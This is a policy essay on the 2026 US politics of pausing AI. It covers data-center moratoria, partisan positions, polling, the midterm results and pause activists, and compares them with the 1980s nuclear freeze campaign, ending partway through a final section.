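Almost none of the others attacked Sanders either. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that they might be waiting for the midterm results. They had reason not to rule the idea out. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a data-center moratorium, in late 2025, most Democrats asked about it rejected it, but within a year candidates from both parties were proposing pauses in their own states.

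Support for halting AI may not spread as quickly as opposition to data centers. People can see a data center and blame it for their electricity bills, which gives local politicians something to oppose. The danger Sanders describes is larger but more speculative, and no mayor or governor can prevent it alone.

### The Democrats and data centers

In March 2026 Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York congresswoman, proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers. Khanna did not go as far, which Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) described in May as his biggest disagreement with Sanders. He later backed a pause in three states. The table shows how positions on data centers differed before the November election.

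| Politician | Party | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Independent; Democrat | National moratorium |
| Frank Pallone, congressman from New Jersey | Democrat | His own proposal for a national moratorium |
| Kathy Hochul, governor of New York | Democrat | One-year state moratorium |
| Ro Khanna, congressman from California | Democrat | Pause in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin |
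| Amy Acton, candidate for governor of Ohio | Democrat | "Conditional moratorium" |
| Mike Rogers, Senate candidate in Michigan | Republican | One-year moratorium |
| Stacy Garrity, candidate for governor of Pennsylvania | Republican | "Pause" |
| Mark Kelly, senator from Arizona | Democrat | None where the community does not want them |
| Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker, senators from Maryland and New Jersey | Democrats | Make data centers pay their own energy costs |
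| JB Pritzker, governor of Illinois | Democrat | Withdrew their tax breaks |

New York became the first state with a data center moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Hochul announced a one-year executive order covering the largest facilities. Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had earlier wanted a three-year moratorium, is trying to extend Hochul's through the Responsible Data Center Development Act. She toured Republican and closely divided parts of the state to build support for the bill, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*.

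Hochul is not a progressive, so her order was a sign that the demand had moved towards the centre of the party. Weigel (2026), in *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, thought that other Democrats could no longer leave the issue to the left. In that year's primaries, progressive challengers had attacked the AI industry and the political committees it funds, much as they had attacked AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. They warned voters about the industry's money in advance, so that any advertisement against a challenger would count as evidence for the warning.

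The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, published a video in which Bridget Brink, a House candidate in Michigan, refused to endorse a pause on all data centers. One of her rivals, William Lawrence, had co-founded Sunrise and made his first advertisement about stopping data centers. In Wisconsin, the state legislator Francesca Hong campaigned for governor as the only candidate who wanted a one-year moratorium on the biggest data centers. Her main opponents preferred limits or further study.

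Unions are the biggest obstacle to a pause inside the Democratic Party. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers warned that bans would "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs." It endorsed Matt Maasdam, another candidate in Brink's race, who wanted regulation without a pause. One Democrat compared the dispute to the one over the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which construction workers wanted and environmentalists opposed. Weigel noted that Democrats had not found a position on data centers that satisfied both the union and voters who opposed having one nearby.

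### What advocacy groups asked of candidates

Much of the organised pressure on candidates concerned regulation. In October, Guardrails Action sent politicians a letter on behalf of progressive organisations, threatening "active, mobilized opposition" to anyone who did not commit to safety regulations, according to Gold (2026) in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. On the same day, Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, described a super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit) targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts.

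A broader coalition had written to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. Its letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and asked Congress to leave states free to pass stricter laws. The signers included two liberal groups, Common Cause and Public Citizen, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity," but did not ask for a pause.

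Groups trying to influence Congress commonly describe dangers that might justify a halt, then ask for rules that let development continue. They may think a halt would be a mistake, or that senators would ignore them if they demanded one. Either way, a member of Congress who wanted these groups' approval in 2026 could usually get it without supporting Sanders's bill.

### The Trump administration and its allies

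Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage. A White House official made a similar argument against Hochul's moratorium, accusing Democrats of wanting to "stifle innovation" and weaken the country in its race with China.

JD Vance, the vice president and a likely candidate in 2028, is also suspicious of the companies. When Amodei and other executives called for a slowdown in September, Vance said that their requests for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse." He worries that large companies will use burdensome rules to shut out smaller competitors, according to Stokel-Walker's *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026). Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made the same charge in December, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture."

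This objection has some merit, because a large company can afford audits and delays more easily than a new one, and Amodei would be helping to design rules for a market in which Anthropic is a leader. The objection is much weaker when applied to a halt, which would stop the leading companies first. It also doesn't explain why Sanders, who has no AI company to protect and constantly attacks the industry's owners, wants stricter limits than Amodei does.

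The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The House passed the bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, writes that the White House then failed to get the ban into a defense bill and ordered the Justice Department to act against states that had passed their own protections. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, is arguing for her party, but nearly every Republican senator also voted to let the states keep their laws. That vote did not commit any of them to a pause, or even to a federal safety law.

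### Republicans who want AI restrained

The best-known opponent of AI on the right is Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and now a podcast host. Fortune (2025) wrote that he had "all but declared war on AI" for economic, political and religious reasons. He told listeners that the companies wanted their productivity until robots were ready and would then "toss you aside like trash." His complaint resembles Sanders's argument that AI's purpose is to replace human labor. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) uses the two men as examples of the unlikely allies that the backlash against AI has produced.

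Humans First tries to organise people with such views. Amy Kremer, a longtime figure in the conservative Tea Party movement, chairs the group, and its spokesperson, Chris Barron, campaigned for Trump in 2016. It has protested against data centers and told Republicans to stop pretending that data centers are not an issue. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

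Those two measures fit easily with the administration's view of AI as a contest with China, since export controls are usually meant to hold a rival back. They would do little to slow American companies. The group's protests against data centers are a more direct challenge to Trump's policy.

Humans First seems to have little influence over that policy. People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had access to the White House. Conservative media outlets have disowned it, and critics accuse it of being a front for the left, partly because people with anti-Trump signs came to its protests. Barron replied that the MAGA movement had always grown by converting people, and that he was confident Trump would come to understand what his base wanted.

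Republican candidates had more practical reasons to change their position. Rogers and Garrity endorsed pauses on data centers while running in states where many voters opposed new centers. Carlson suggested that Vance might support a moratorium before most of his Democratic rivals did. That would be a sharp turn for Vance, but he has already criticised the AI companies while defending rapid development.

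The Republican opponents of AI also lack money. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved, counts "MAGA populists" as one of six factions, but they were not among the three that spent heavily in the midterms.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 organisations from both left and right endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. The signers are more varied than the Democratic coalition on data centers. They include the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies on the right, and Progressive Democrats of America on the left. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed, as did Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology.

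The declaration lets people who dislike each other's politics agree in public. A Christian organisation can sign out of concern for families and human dignity, and a union out of concern for jobs, without either supporting the other's party. Politicians would also find it harder to dismiss as a left-wing project than a statement signed only by progressives.

The declaration's breadth is also a weakness, because "keeping humans in charge" could mean a halt, an audit or a rule that a person must be able to switch a system off. Pause AI and a group that only wants safer chatbots can both support the phrase. The declaration is better evidence of shared concern than of agreement on what Congress should do, and it doesn't commit any senator or representative to a vote.

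### What voters in each party think

Neither party has persuaded the public that it can manage AI. AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported these results:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly: all adults | 64% |
| AI is developing too quickly: Democrats | 76% |
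| AI is developing too quickly: Republicans | 54% |
| Trust the Democrats more to handle AI | 23% |
| Trust the Republicans more to handle AI | 21% |
| Trust neither party to do a good job | 39% |

On the question about speed, majorities in both parties favor slower AI development, but the gap between the parties is 22 points. Kehler remembered no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats on the nuclear freeze. By that comparison, opinion on AI is less bipartisan, and a Republican politician who favors rapid development can still appeal to a large minority of the party's voters.

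Thinking that AI is moving too fast is also very different from wanting the government to stop it. Some of the 64 percent might be satisfied with tests and audits. About half of adults said promoting innovation should be a high priority for the government, though about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports a survey in which 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Slightly fewer than half thought competing with China, his main argument against slowing down, should be a high priority. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about this than about protecting workers, so the argument may still persuade Republicans.

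By contrast, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, from the same month, found a significant Democratic advantage. It also found that nearly two thirds of voters favored regulation. Rasmussen surveyed voters and AP-NORC surveyed all adults, which may explain part of the difference. AP-NORC also let people say that they trusted neither party, and that was the most common answer. The Democrats may not have won much trust, even if they lead when people have to choose between the parties.

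Other polls come closer to the question of a halt. In late October, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A Politico poll that Giella cites found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. On 1 December, the newsletter Transformer published a poll with a headline that said voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Sanders's demand seems to have an audience well beyond the few politicians who have endorsed it.

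### AI in the November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. How much AI contributed is disputed, partly because the best-known figures measure different things. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on election day and cited by Stokel-Walker, 42 percent of registered voters said limits on new data centers were very important to them or their top issue.

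These numbers suggest that AI is much more salient than the freeze was in 1984, when 16 percent of voters in ABC's exit poll had it in mind. But people can call several issues major factors, and the NBC question combined AI with data centers, so a voter angry about an electricity bill and one who feared human extinction could both have said yes. Neither poll shows that AI changed how people voted.

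Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a publication about AI policy, which would have had good reason to present AI as decisive. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. The two views are similar, because AI could have added to general anger about prices and wealthy interests without being the reason most people gave for their vote.

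The data-center measures are firmer evidence because voters were deciding on that subject alone. Counts vary by source and date. Gage found that 40 of 41 local measures across ten states went against the industry, while Giella counted 46 of 47.

Before the election, Brown (2026) reported in *At Least 39 Data Center Measures Will Be on the Ballot* that some of the measures could ban data centers in a community, which gave them more force than the advisory votes on the nuclear freeze. Analysts told him that the opposition came from voters in both parties. The communities that voted were not typical, because someone there had already been angry enough to get a measure on the ballot. But national polls also found majority opposition. The University of Massachusetts Amherst found that 65 percent of people opposed an AI data center in their community and 11 percent supported one, and Gallup found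 that 70 percent were opposed.

None of these voters were voting on whether to halt AI. A ban on a local data center may only move it to another county. Such bans could limit the industry if enough states adopted them, and investors took that possibility seriously. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 percent of the planned expansion of American data-center capacity.

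Campaign spending also favored the side that wanted limits. By 6 November, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from committees supporting safety or populist restrictions and $27.9 million from the industry's side. Two of the populist committees, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Leading the Future, the main industry committee, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina.

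The landslide makes those results look better than they otherwise might, because any Republican in a close race was in trouble that year, whatever the advertisements were about. The results may impress politicians anyway. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had complained in the summer that his Democratic colleagues were too nervous about the industry's money, and Hashim expected members of Congress to fear that money less after November.

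The industry has the money to try again. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Those gifts alone total well over twice what the industry's committees had spent by early November.

### Plans for the Congress that meets in January 2027

The Democrats' most developed plan is for regulated pacing. In the summer Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with safety and transparency requirements for the most advanced AI. After the election Trahan decided to strengthen it. Her updated version would give independent evaluators access inside the largest AI laboratories and require companies to report near misses as well as serious incidents. The government could order a company to fix a problem, or pause its models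 if the company failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk.

Trahan's proposal is close to Amodei's, which includes embedded evaluators and the power to block dangerous training. Of the proposals with a realistic chance of becoming law, it is the closest to an AI pause. But it would let companies continue unless officials found a specific failure, while Sanders would start by stopping all of them.

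Hashim predicted that a bill even stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. It would require testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and would override fewer state laws. On the morning after the election, the Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need only four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which takes 60 votes.

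Trump could still veto it. If every member voted, an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. On those numbers, that would require 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House, so Republican support matters much more than the size of the Democratic victory suggests. Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill anyway, because the defeat could lead him to change advisers and the companies were becoming less hostile to regulation. Sacks's attack on Amodei's plan a month later was discouraging.

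The Democrats may also disagree among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) pointed out that the many different kinds of Democrats who had won had little consensus on AI, and that voters would judge them in 2028 by what they had done about it. Several groups are already competing to influence them. Two days after the election, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress asked the new Congress for AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The following week, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) described another effort to prepare the party for the presidential election.

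Data centers could be an early test of how far the new majority will go. Pallone, who proposed his own national moratorium in June, is in line to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where he could hold hearings on it and put it to a vote. He would have to overcome opposition from the electricians' union and from some Democrats who have so far asked only that data centers pay their own bills. Sanders has no ally in a similar position who supports a halt to AI itself.

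## Which lessons carry over to an AI pause

Few members of Congress support a halt to AI, so some activists are trying to build the kind of mass movement that brought the freeze to Congress in 1982. In *The Nation* in September 2026, Lovely told them they did not need to "reinvent the wheel." Forsberg replaced a technical argument about weapons with one demand anyone could understand. The demand attracted pacifists, retired admirals, labor unions, and people who wanted a balanced budget.

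Irreplaceable is the group that has copied the Freeze most directly. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders founded it, and it launched in August 2026, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Its walkout on 20 October took place across 50 cities and college campuses, but the reported crowds were small. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) counted dozens of students at SUNY Purchase, a state college. The movement is also small in Britain, where about 300 people marched through London in February. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a report by one of the organisers, calls that march the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI.

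These numbers are tiny beside the Central Park crowd, but that march came more than two years after Forsberg published her Call, while Irreplaceable was only about two months old. Still, Irreplaceable invited the comparison by telling supporters that a million people marched in 1982 and "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." That account omits Gorbachev's role and the five years that passed before the INF Treaty.

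Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimated that protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of position by 20 to 40 percentage points and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. Harrison spent only a few hours on each case and had taken part in AI protests, so these are rough guesses by someone with a stake in the answer. But the historical evidence also suggests that the movement had more influence on Reagan's decision to negotiate than on the treaties.

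Rothman thinks the activists have chosen a bad model in the Freeze. On 1 December he called people who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents" and repeated Krauthammer's charge that the nuclear freeze made no strategic sense. "Dogmatic" describes the Freeze poorly, since Forsberg chose a moderate demand and the sponsors in Congress accepted many compromises. Krauthammer's charge is harder to dismiss, because people who want an AI pause also have to explain why a rival government would stop and how anyone would know if it cheated.

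### When to turn to elections

Forsberg and Sommaripa left electoral politics until last. In Irreplaceable's *Our Plan*, elections come third of five steps.

| Step | The Freeze, 1980 to 1984 | Irreplaceable, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win over the peace groups | 2026: recruit people angry about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effects on children |
| 2 | Win over the major interest groups | 2027: form a coalition and agree on a federal programme |
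| 3 | Educate the broad public | 2028: press every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" |
| 4 | Enter electoral politics | 2029: push a new president and Congress to act in their first hundred days |
| 5 | | 2030: have binding rules in place by 1 January |

Irreplaceable plans for a law, which the Freeze's four stages did not include. But it allows less than a year between the inauguration and its deadline for enacting the rules. The law to end nuclear testing took about a year to pass, even though Russia had already stopped testing.

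The Freeze's plan and Irreplaceable's plan both culminate in a presidential election. Irreplaceable's is less risky than the Freeze's was in 1984 because Trump's term ends in January 2029, so it does not require defeating a popular incumbent. It still requires a president who will sign the law.

Congress is unlikely to wait for either. Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill a month after Irreplaceable launched. Trahan's stronger version of the FRONTIER Act could come to a vote in early 2027, when Irreplaceable will still be building its coalition. Kennedy disrupted the Freeze campaign's schedule in much the same way.

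### Where the comparison breaks down

*Fears about technology causing extinction are not unprecedented* (Capelouto, 2026) describes parallels found in newspaper archives between the debates over nuclear power and AI, as well as limits to the analogy. Some of the differences affect how much a movement would gain if a party's leaders adopted its demand and campaigned on it.

**Private companies.** The US government bought its nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop a missile by refusing to pay for it. Even the House alone could hold up the money, which gave Democrats some power while Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House. Private companies pay for most AI development, so Congress can't stop it the same way. It would have to pass a law and either get the president's signature or override a veto. Needing a law makes a party's support more useful, because the majority's leaders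 largely decide what comes to a vote, but it also makes one party's support less likely to be enough.

Activists can also act against companies through the courts, without Congress. In November a coalition of nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze the development of advanced AI, which the coalition says spreads bioweapons and cyberattacks (Common Dreams, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). A court order would bind the companies whichever party was in power, though judges may be reluctant to halt an industry over a catastrophe that has not happened.

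Harrison found that protesters could beat powerful companies, citing genetically modified crops as an example. European opinion turned against the crops between 1996 and 1999, by which time Europe had in effect stopped approving new ones. Farmers, consumer groups, environmentalists and religious organisations all took part in the campaign.

**China.** The Freeze wanted two governments with roughly equal arsenals to stop together. The five companies in the lawsuit are all American, and Trump fears that the United States would lose its advantage if they slowed down. China might refuse to pause because it could be stuck in second place, the same reason Soviet leaders refused a freeze in 1964.

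On 29 April, Sanders brought American and Chinese experts together at the Capitol and called for common safety standards and progress towards a treaty, according to Common Dreams. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes an international pause as "the whole point of our movement," because both companies and countries want to win the race.

A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the same as overriding a veto, so at least 11 Republicans would probably have to support it. Being tied to one party would therefore hurt a movement that wants a treaty more than one that only wants a domestic law.

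An AI pause has the same verification problem as a ban on making warheads. Satellite images can show a large data center, but not whether its computers are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Engineers can also make models more capable by improving the software, which requires no new building. Trahan's inspectors could check American companies, but checking Chinese ones would require Beijing's consent. *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

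Forsberg preferred a complete ban because it was easier to verify. By the same reasoning, a ban on all large new data centers would be easier to check than a ban on training certain models, but it would also stop many uses of AI that few people want to ban.

Ties to one party hurt a movement more when people doubt that a pause can be verified, because the movement has to convince people who distrust its allies. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries "immense risks" but denies that the safety movement's ideas would meaningfully reduce them. Another warning from a Democrat is unlikely to persuade someone who holds that view, but a workable inspection plan backed by former defense or intelligence officials might. Colby's endorsement helped make the freeze respectable in the same way.

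Weapons programmes moved slowly enough to allow a four-year campaign. Reagan ordered 100 MX missiles in 1981, and Congress was still arguing over the number in 1985. Activists may not have that long with AI. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that what humanity did "over the next year" would have great consequences (Wilkins 2026, *Urgent Calls To Halt AI Race Grow*).

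Executives have reasons to exaggerate how fast their technology is advancing. But if Wang is even roughly right, rules that arrive in 2030 could be too late. Such a short timeline would make an alliance with a party more useful, because the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and a new movement cannot build comparable power by then. It would also make a failed alliance harder to recover from. The peace movement had time to recover from Mondale's defeat in 1984 and win a testing law eight years later.

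A freeze would have cost military contractors money, so they had little reason to want one. By contrast, some AI executives have asked for limits or voiced fears about AI, and Irreplaceable quoted two of them to advertise its walkout. Amodei wants to slow the improvement of AI models, and Altman fears that people could lose control of the future. Irreplaceable also quoted Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

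These warnings help activists much as Kennan's endorsement helped the Freeze, because opponents cannot easily say that the critics do not understand the technology. They also leave activists less reliant on a party to make the concern respectable. But some activists distrust the executives. In a September statement published by Common Dreams (2026), the digital rights group Fight for the Future urged people to treat AI as a serious danger without trusting the men who run the industry.

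The history of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, gives some support to that distrust. Harrison notes that the chemical company DuPont backed an international agreement to limit CFCs once it saw a more profitable market for substitutes it could make. An AI company might similarly support rules that it can afford to follow but its rivals cannot.

The larger danger is that a party adopts the executives' version of a slowdown, with only short delays between models. That would let the party claim to support a slowdown while keeping the industry's goodwill. This makes tying the campaign to the Democrats riskier, since they could back the milder proposal instead, just as senators in 1983 could back the build-down.

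**Election spending.** Freeze Voter raised roughly $11 million in 2026 prices, less than a sixth of what AI super PACs spent on the midterms. The industry was already preparing a year before the vote, when Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Leading the Future had an offshoot, Build American AI, to advertise for federal regulation in place of state laws.

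The other side has also paid for advertising not tied to a candidate. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute began an $8 million campaign called "Protect What's Human" in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

The AI industry's political spending makes a party's support more useful to a pause campaign. A senator who opposes the companies alone risks millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but the industry would find it harder to punish a whole party. However, it could then put most of its money behind the other party.

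**Partisan division.** Republicans and Democrats already disagree more about AI than they did about the freeze, and a movement can widen the gap without endorsing anyone. The later version of Irreplaceable's walkout page lists 22 partners, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, and none is obviously conservative. Irreplaceable also takes donations through ActBlue, a payment service for Democratic candidates and progressive groups.

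Conservatives who want restraint on AI face suspicion too. The Miami Herald reported that Humans First began inside the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with past links to the effective altruism movement. These ties make it easier for critics on the right to call the group a front.

A campaign for an AI pause cannot assume the left will support it either. In *How AI divided New York’s democratic socialists*, Capelouto (2026) reported that members agreed the AI industry was bad but disagreed about why. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously* argues that AI safety advocates underrate the organised left as a partner, and tries to persuade left-wing organisers that AI is more capable than they think.

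Of these differences, partisan division adds most to the disadvantage of tying a pause campaign to one party. In 1984 Republicans could favour a freeze and still vote for Reagan, so their support for the freeze had little effect on him. Republicans who worry about AI today might likewise favour limits without changing their vote, or they might stop supporting limits once they associate them with Democrats.

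### Fix the wording before legislators do

The Freeze campaign never settled on an authoritative text, so organisers could not point to an agreed version and say that members of Congress had abandoned it.

A fixed text would not have stopped the amendments, because the sponsors still needed moderates' votes. Loose wording also helped, because it let towns, churches and unions endorse the idea without first agreeing on which aircraft it covered, and let Kennedy leave difficult details to the negotiators.

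Irreplaceable's demand is looser still. Its walkout slogan was "Freeze AI Now." Its home page defines a slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks, while its careers page refers to preventing superintelligence that poses such risks. Protesters at OpenAI wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. A freeze would stop the companies immediately, whereas a ban on superintelligence would let them continue until someone decided they were getting too close.

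PauseAI's proposal is more definite. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, eventually based on a binding treaty, though "advanced" still needs a definition.

An AI campaign could keep a short slogan for the public and also write a draft bill. The bill would have to specify which AI models it covers, who measures them, when the pause starts, what ends it and what happens if China refuses to join. Activists should also decide which amendments would make them oppose their own bill. A clause that ended the pause automatically after a few months would be an obvious candidate, since companies could wait until it expired.

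### Delay entry into Congress

After Kennedy took up the freeze in 1982, the campaign's organisers spent much of the next year defending a resolution that had no power to stop any weapon. They had cautioned in their own strategy document against taking the campaign to Washington too early.

But the early move also brought publicity and forced the White House to respond. Kehler's Massachusetts referendum also came earlier than the plan called for, and it gave the movement its first evidence of support among Reagan voters. The organisers could not have stopped a senator from introducing a popular idea anyway.

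The advice to wait carries over least well to AI, because members of Congress have already written several bills. Waiting until 2029 would leave the companies and the more cautious advocacy groups to argue over the FRONTIER Act without anyone who wants a pause. They could get the government's power to stop training removed, and few people outside Washington would notice.

PauseAI argues that a movement must already be able to use a political opening when one suddenly comes. Harrison gives the example of Germany, where activists had spent decades building organisations that could respond. The 2011 meltdown at Fukushima in Japan set off mass protests in Germany. Chancellor Angela Merkel had recently extended the life of the country's nuclear plants, but facing state elections in which the Greens threatened her party, she announced a moratorium on nuclear power. Parliament later approved a phase-out.

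A movement for an AI pause could send a small team of lawyers and technical experts to Congress now, while most of its organisers keep recruiting elsewhere. Asking local groups to drop their own work and follow every amendment would be a mistake.

### Keep sponsors from both parties

The best argument for bipartisan sponsorship is the record of Hatfield, a Republican who proposed a freeze in 1979 and was still working to end nuclear testing in 1992. By contrast, House Democrats dropped most of their 1986 arms control measures, which had little Republican support, before the Reykjavik summit.

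But Republican sponsors did not guarantee success. Hatfield and Conte could not stop most of their party from voting with Reagan. Winning over moderates in both parties also meant weakening the text. A movement cannot make Republicans sponsor its bill if they see no advantage in it.

The announced sponsors of the superintelligence ban, Sanders and Casar, are both on the left. The FRONTIER Act started with a Republican cosponsor, Jay Obernolte, which gives it an advantage over any pause bill. Activists who want a pause could look for a Republican to write a separate bill, so that supporters wouldn't have to endorse Sanders's wider attack on the industry.

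A campaign for an AI pause may reach Republicans better through churches than through progressive organisations. Lovely cites Maar's conclusion that religious groups were the Freeze's most significant backers, with the Catholic bishops as its "moral backbone." Religious organisations also joined the left and the right in the March 2026 declaration on human control of AI.

The declaration also shows a drawback of this approach. According to Dawn, its specific measures included a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Both parties could vote for all of these measures while the companies kept training stronger models.

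### Seek binding measures, not resolutions

Dozens of House members voted for both the freeze resolution and the MX missile. The later limits on specific weapons and tests were harder to evade.

Resolutions and referendums still had some value. They gave volunteers a task they could complete, and the wave of protest in 1982 helped push Reagan into arms talks before Congress had passed anything binding. Binding measures also attract fewer supporters, as the campaign found when it asked Congress to stop funding weapons tests.

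Irreplaceable already calls for binding rules. Politicians will be tempted to offer a resolution declaring that humans must control AI, which almost anyone could support. A better test of a measure is whether it lets officials stop a particular training run and imposes penalties large enough to matter on a company that ignores their order.

Some local votes on data centers are also binding, but they may be a poor substitute for a pause because a company can build elsewhere or use its existing computers more efficiently. Activists can use these campaigns to recruit people and pressure investors, but should not count each cancelled data center as a step towards ending dangerous research.

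### Keep money and local groups separate from election campaigns

Mondale's defeat left many of Freeze Voter's volunteers without an obvious task. Activists who worked independently, such as the Nevada protesters, could keep going whoever was president.

Freeze Voter was legally separate from the Freeze campaign, but that alone did not protect the campaign, because Freeze Voter still took experienced staff from it. A useful separation would have kept people and money in the local groups through 1985.

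There is also a serious argument for taking part in elections. Politicians often ignore supporters who will not vote or campaign on an issue, and the Freeze had 70 percent support before 1984 but did not stop the MX missile. Oregon activists helped elect Kopetski, who sponsored the nuclear testing moratorium. Labor unions and the Christian Right gained lasting power partly because their parties needed their votes.

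Irreplaceable plans to support any politician who endorses its three demands in 2028, an offer that need not favour one party. It also threatens to fill town halls in 2029 when they are held by members of Congress who side with the industry. The town hall tactic could work after an election defeat as well as a victory, but only if the group's local chapters still exist and have money.

The October walkout suggests that the pause movement's weakness may be its reliance on campuses, which made up 19 of the 22 planned sites on an early list. Students can organise quickly, but many leave after a few years, and campuses are unlikely places to meet the Republican voters whose support a treaty would need. The Freeze had churches, unions and town meetings that stayed in the same communities for decades.

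Funding for the pause movement is also less secure than it appears from total spending. Super PACs that favoured restrictions spent tens of millions of dollars on the midterms, but PauseAI warned that its funds would last only until October 2026. Before the 2028 election, donors who care about both elections and local organising could guarantee local groups a budget for the following year, whoever wins.

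### Decide beforehand which partial victory to accept

Freeze organisers had trouble celebrating the limit on the MX missile programme. If the movement had decided in advance that halving the programme was a realistic goal, and had told volunteers so, it could have presented the May 1985 vote as a success.

Announcing a fallback has risks, however. Opponents can offer it immediately and refuse to go further. It can also divide a coalition whose members want different things. A movement that commits too firmly to a fallback could also miss a better opportunity, since nobody in 1980 could have predicted that a Soviet leader would stop nuclear testing unilaterally.

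The choice is especially difficult for Irreplaceable because its three demands are easy to separate. A party could offer "a say" through public consultation and "a stake" through help for workers, but leave out the slowdown. Democrats are already working on help for workers. *Gallego rolls out ambitious plan to insulate workers against AI* (Everett, 2026) describes a proposal by Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona. Such a plan might do a lot of good, but helping people who lose their jobs does not slow AI development.

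For people who want a pause, a reasonable minimum would be a law that gives the government the power to stop dangerous training and the inspectors to know when to use it. This law would fall well short of what Sanders wants, but a later president or Congress could use the same power for a full pause, which makes it more valuable than a single short delay. Activists would still have to judge whether officials were likely to use the power, since an administration that opposes any slowdown could decline to.

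### The case for a party

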